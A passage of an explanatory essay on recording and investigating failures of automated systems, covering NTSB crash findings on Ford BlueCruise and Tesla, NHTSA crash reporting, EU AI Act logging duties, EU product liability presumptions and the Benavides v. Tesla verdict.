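Reading the data required Ford's help, and Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier. NTSB investigators write that without that help, neither they nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. No US rule required Ford to record whether it was on. The federal standard for event data recorders covers basics such as speed. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the recording time from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10, but added no requirement to record data about automation. The NTSB had asked for one in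 2017. NHTSA planned to start work on one, then dropped the plan in 2025.

In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes Ford's response that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Even so, one of its modules missed a fatal crash, and nobody has explained why.

### What the Katy data did not explain

The Tesla that crashed in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 had saved much more useful data. It drove straight through a junction where the road ended and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator "all the way to 100%" and reached 73 mph, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

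The NTSB published a preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), on 15 July, less than four weeks after the crash. Data recovered from the car showed that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator fully. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit.

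The pedal record contradicts the idea that the software chose the speed, but it doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone held searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches might suggest that he wanted to go faster, but he could also have pressed the accelerator while unconscious or mistaken it for the brake. The pedal record would be the same in all three cases.

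The public account also doesn't show what the software was doing. If pressing the accelerator overrode only its control of speed, it may still have been steering as the car approached the junction. The pedal record doesn't explain why the car allowed full acceleration on a residential street that ended at a house, which is a question about Tesla's design. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although The Next Web's summary says the agency named the driver as the cause.

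### What a useful record contains

A good record lets an investigator follow a failure from one component to the next:

| What to save | Question it helps answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, such as camera images | What could the system have detected? | Storage, and the privacy of people nearby |
| Each component's output to the next | Where did the error enter? | May reveal the design to competitors |
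| Exact software and model versions | Which program was running? | Keeping old versions usable |
| Settings | Was a safety feature off? | Little |
| Human interventions | What did people do or decide? | Surveillance of drivers and staff |
| Times from one shared clock | What happened first? | Engineering work across suppliers |

Raw inputs let engineers rerun the failure on a new version of the system, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. But without the outputs at each interface, investigators may not know which component to repair. For example, Naveed and colleagues mention language models that look up documents before answering. A poor answer may come from missing documents, irrelevant documents, or poor use of good ones, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

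Records should include a car's settings because owners change them. Ford, for example, let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking. Records should also include human interventions, from a driver pressing a pedal to a remote assistant's one-word reply. If two modules' clocks differ by half a second, their records could reverse the apparent order of a warning and the driver's response. A car at 72 mph travels 16 metres in that time.

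Storage is expensive mainly for raw inputs. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 two-megapixel pictures a second at three bytes per pixel. Uncompressed, that is 1.44 gigabytes a second, or more than five terabytes an hour. If the perception software also tracks 100 objects and records 100 bytes about each ten times a second, it adds only 0.36 gigabytes an hour. A car could therefore keep every label and predicted path for weeks, and continuously overwrite its pictures unless something triggers a save.

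People can investigate only the failures that trigger a save of the car's data. A collision is an obvious trigger, but it would miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything. Hard braking, a takeover by a person, or a complaint received within a few hours could also trigger a save. The company will still miss events that the car's software doesn't detect as unusual.

Privacy and trade secrecy are better reasons to limit who can read a record than to keep no record. A sealed record that only an accident investigator or a court can open exposes much less than one the company can browse for other purposes. Investigators also need a way to read the record without the maker's cooperation, and they had no such way with the Fords.

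### A recommendation without a version

Liu and Chen, whose stock-picking system performed badly for part of 2026, describe more precisely what a missing version number prevents. In March 2026, the engineers gave each type of model its own lookup for finding the trained model the program was supposed to use. Previously, all types had shared one.

Imagine an archive that contains a recommendation and the later share price, but not which run of the program produced the recommendation. The old lookup could have produced it, and so could the new one. In Liu and Chen's notation, E is the archive, M is a set of stated assumptions, and H(E; M) is the set of all histories compatible with both. If at least one history is compatible, the archive settles a claim C only when

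C(h₁) = C(h₂) for all h₁ and h₂ in H(E; M).

The archive is enough to establish that the share price fell, which happened in both histories, but not whether the new lookup produced the recommendation, which happened in only one. A saved link from the recommendation to the run that produced it, with that run's code, settings and data, would rule out one of the two histories.

Even with that link, engineers couldn't tell whether the other lookup would have avoided a loss. They could run both lookups on the saved data and compare the recommendations, but a loss on the account also depends on later decisions and on the market. The operator also influenced the trades, by judging at the opening which shares could be bought and, if he or she chose, picking substitutes from a list about three times as long as the main selection. Liu and Chen therefore propose a second link, from each recommendation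 to the trade that someone made. They have not yet tested whether their scheme improves diagnosis.

Their records also show why a log should distinguish proposals from changes. In June 2026, a language model reviewing the system suggested changing a date setting that had no effect in the mode then in use. A note from two days later records that the proposal was skipped. An investigator who saw only the suggestion might have blamed a change that was never made.

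### Recorders for robots and cars

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously save sensor data and the machine's relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. The proposal is sound, but in a layered system the storage is usually better used for the outputs that components pass to each other than for a learned model's internal state.

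Existing law requires less. UN Regulation No. 157, which applies in the EU and many other countries but not in the United States, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver watching the road. It requires a "data storage system for automated driving" that logs when the system is switched on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when it starts an emergency manoeuvre, and when a serious fault occurs. Each entry has a time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The log must have room for 2,500 entries, meant to cover about six months. It can show whether a person or the software was driving, but it holds no labels or predicted paths, so it would not have shown why Uber's car failed to stop.

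The EU also requires event data recorders in all new passenger cars, which must record the status of systems such as emergency braking and lane keeping. NTSB investigators think this would in effect capture partial automation like BlueCruise, although the rules don't mention it by name. To protect drivers, EU law requires anonymised data and gives national authorities access only for accident research and analysis. That may limit how much the recorder helps an injured person in court.

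### Which crashes reach the regulator

NHTSA can only investigate crashes it knows about, so its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The order, in force since 16 June 2025, applies if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, the five-day deadline also applies if the crash leads to a tow-away, and companies report many less serious crashes monthly. A company that fails to report may have to pay up to $27,874 per violation per day.

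The five days begin only when the company learns of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford's data connection was not designed to detect such crashes. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports on partial automation, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford filed 35. In 83 percent of Tesla's reports, the company had learned of the incident from data sent by the car. These counts can't show whether Tesla's cars crash more often with automation engaged, because a company that monitors its cars closely will also find more crashes. The NTSB now recommends that new cars with partial automation automatically notify the manufacturer of a crash.

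Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that these may be critical details. Omitting the version seems hardest to justify, because without it outsiders can't check whether crashes increased after a particular release, though NHTSA can.

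In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order as it is and said it was planning to make it a permanent regulation. The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. The order therefore still doesn't cover passing a school bus without a collision, and NHTSA has to learn of such cases from complaints, the press or its own questions.

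### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies similar ideas to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess credit. Providers must design these systems to log events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must notify the authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for layered systems because a repair can erase the combination of layers that failed.

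Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision". This right covers most of the listed high-risk uses. It appears to require an account of the decision process, not of the model's weights, so a lender might satisfy it by naming the factors that counted and the point at which a person reviewed the case. The earlier experiments with LIME, SHAP and Phi-2 suggest that someone should check such an account against the system before sending it.

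An EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The incident and explanation duties depend on the same classification, so they should have little practical effect before then. Cars remain largely outside these duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

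European data protection law already gives people some rights over fully automated decisions. After a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator can examine the material and decide what she may see.

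### When nobody can show the cause

Records and reports reduce the number of unexplained failures, but some will remain, and liability law determines who bears the loss. Normally an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) keeps that burden of proof but makes it easier to meet. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product.

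Suppose a robot lawnmower that finds obstacles with a learned model injures a child. Once the parents show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the mower was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the parents prove an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the parents establish a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

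Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the parents may still face excessive difficulty in proving their case because it is technically complex. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The parents then only have to show that the mower was likely to have been defective, or that a defect was likely to have caused the injury. They could do this with reports of similar injuries or tests on the same model of mower. The court then presumes whatever they have shown to be likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example with a log showing that someone had removed the safety guard.

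The directive helps less when a company kept no records. A company that never recorded the obstacle detector's output may have nothing to disclose, and so may not count as having refused. The parents could still rely on the rule about complexity, but they would have less evidence that a defect was likely. Logs may also be deleted before a lawsuit begins, because the AI Act's minimum retention period is six months, while an injured person usually has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible.

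EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If one is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. National laws can also differ on whether a manufacturer is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product. Older products generally stay under the 1985 rules, so for years people injured by similar mowers could have different rights.

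The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused loan. A separate proposal would have made some other claims about AI easier to pursue, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

American courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, but someone has to know that it exists. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. While he bent to look for his phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

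Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have key data from the car. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data on a chip from the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. Electrek, a trade site, wrote in an article highly critical of Tesla that a judge sanctioned the company for withholding crash data. That claim would need to be checked against the court's order. The plaintiffs got the data partly because someone had kept the chip.

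In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Punitive damages made up $200 million of this, although the jury found the driver primarily responsible, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

The case is now before a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence that defects contributed to the crash and that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

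Like the NTSB's findings on Tempe, the verdict doesn't depend on anyone having explained a learned model's outputs.

### Do presumptions punish complexity?

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the Benavides verdict could stifle innovative products, according to Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, as reported by Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and they are arguing about one American verdict with large punitive damages. A related objection to the European presumptions is that a company that has done nothing wrong might lose because its product is hard to understand.

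European product liability has never required proof of fault, so the stronger objection to a presumption in the claimant's favor is that companies will pay for harm their products didn't cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 plausible claims, 60 involve real defects, but technical complexity lets only 20 of those claimants prove their case. The other 40 people with good claims get nothing without a presumption. A presumption lets all 60 succeed, along with any of the 40 unfounded claims that the manufacturer can't rebut. If good logs let it rebut 30 of those, it wrongly pays 10 claims, compared with 35 if poor logs let it rebut only five.

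The usual reply is that the manufacturer controls the evidence. It chooses what the product records, keeps the old software and employs people who understand it, while an injured person can do none of this. The Katy crash suggests that records can also protect a manufacturer, since pedal data quickly weakened the case against Tesla's software. The reply is a good one when the missing evidence is easy to record, such as a version number or a log of labels.

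The argument is less convincing when a company kept thorough records and still can't explain its model, or when the failure arose between several companies' components. When several companies are liable, the directive lets the injured person claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies must then divide the cost among themselves. This leaves the companies, which have the logs, to trace the failure, though a small supplier may find it expensive to prove that its part worked. Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by specifying a minimum record for each kind of product and presuming a defect when that record is missing. A manufacturer could then avoid the presumption by keeping the record, however complex its product was.
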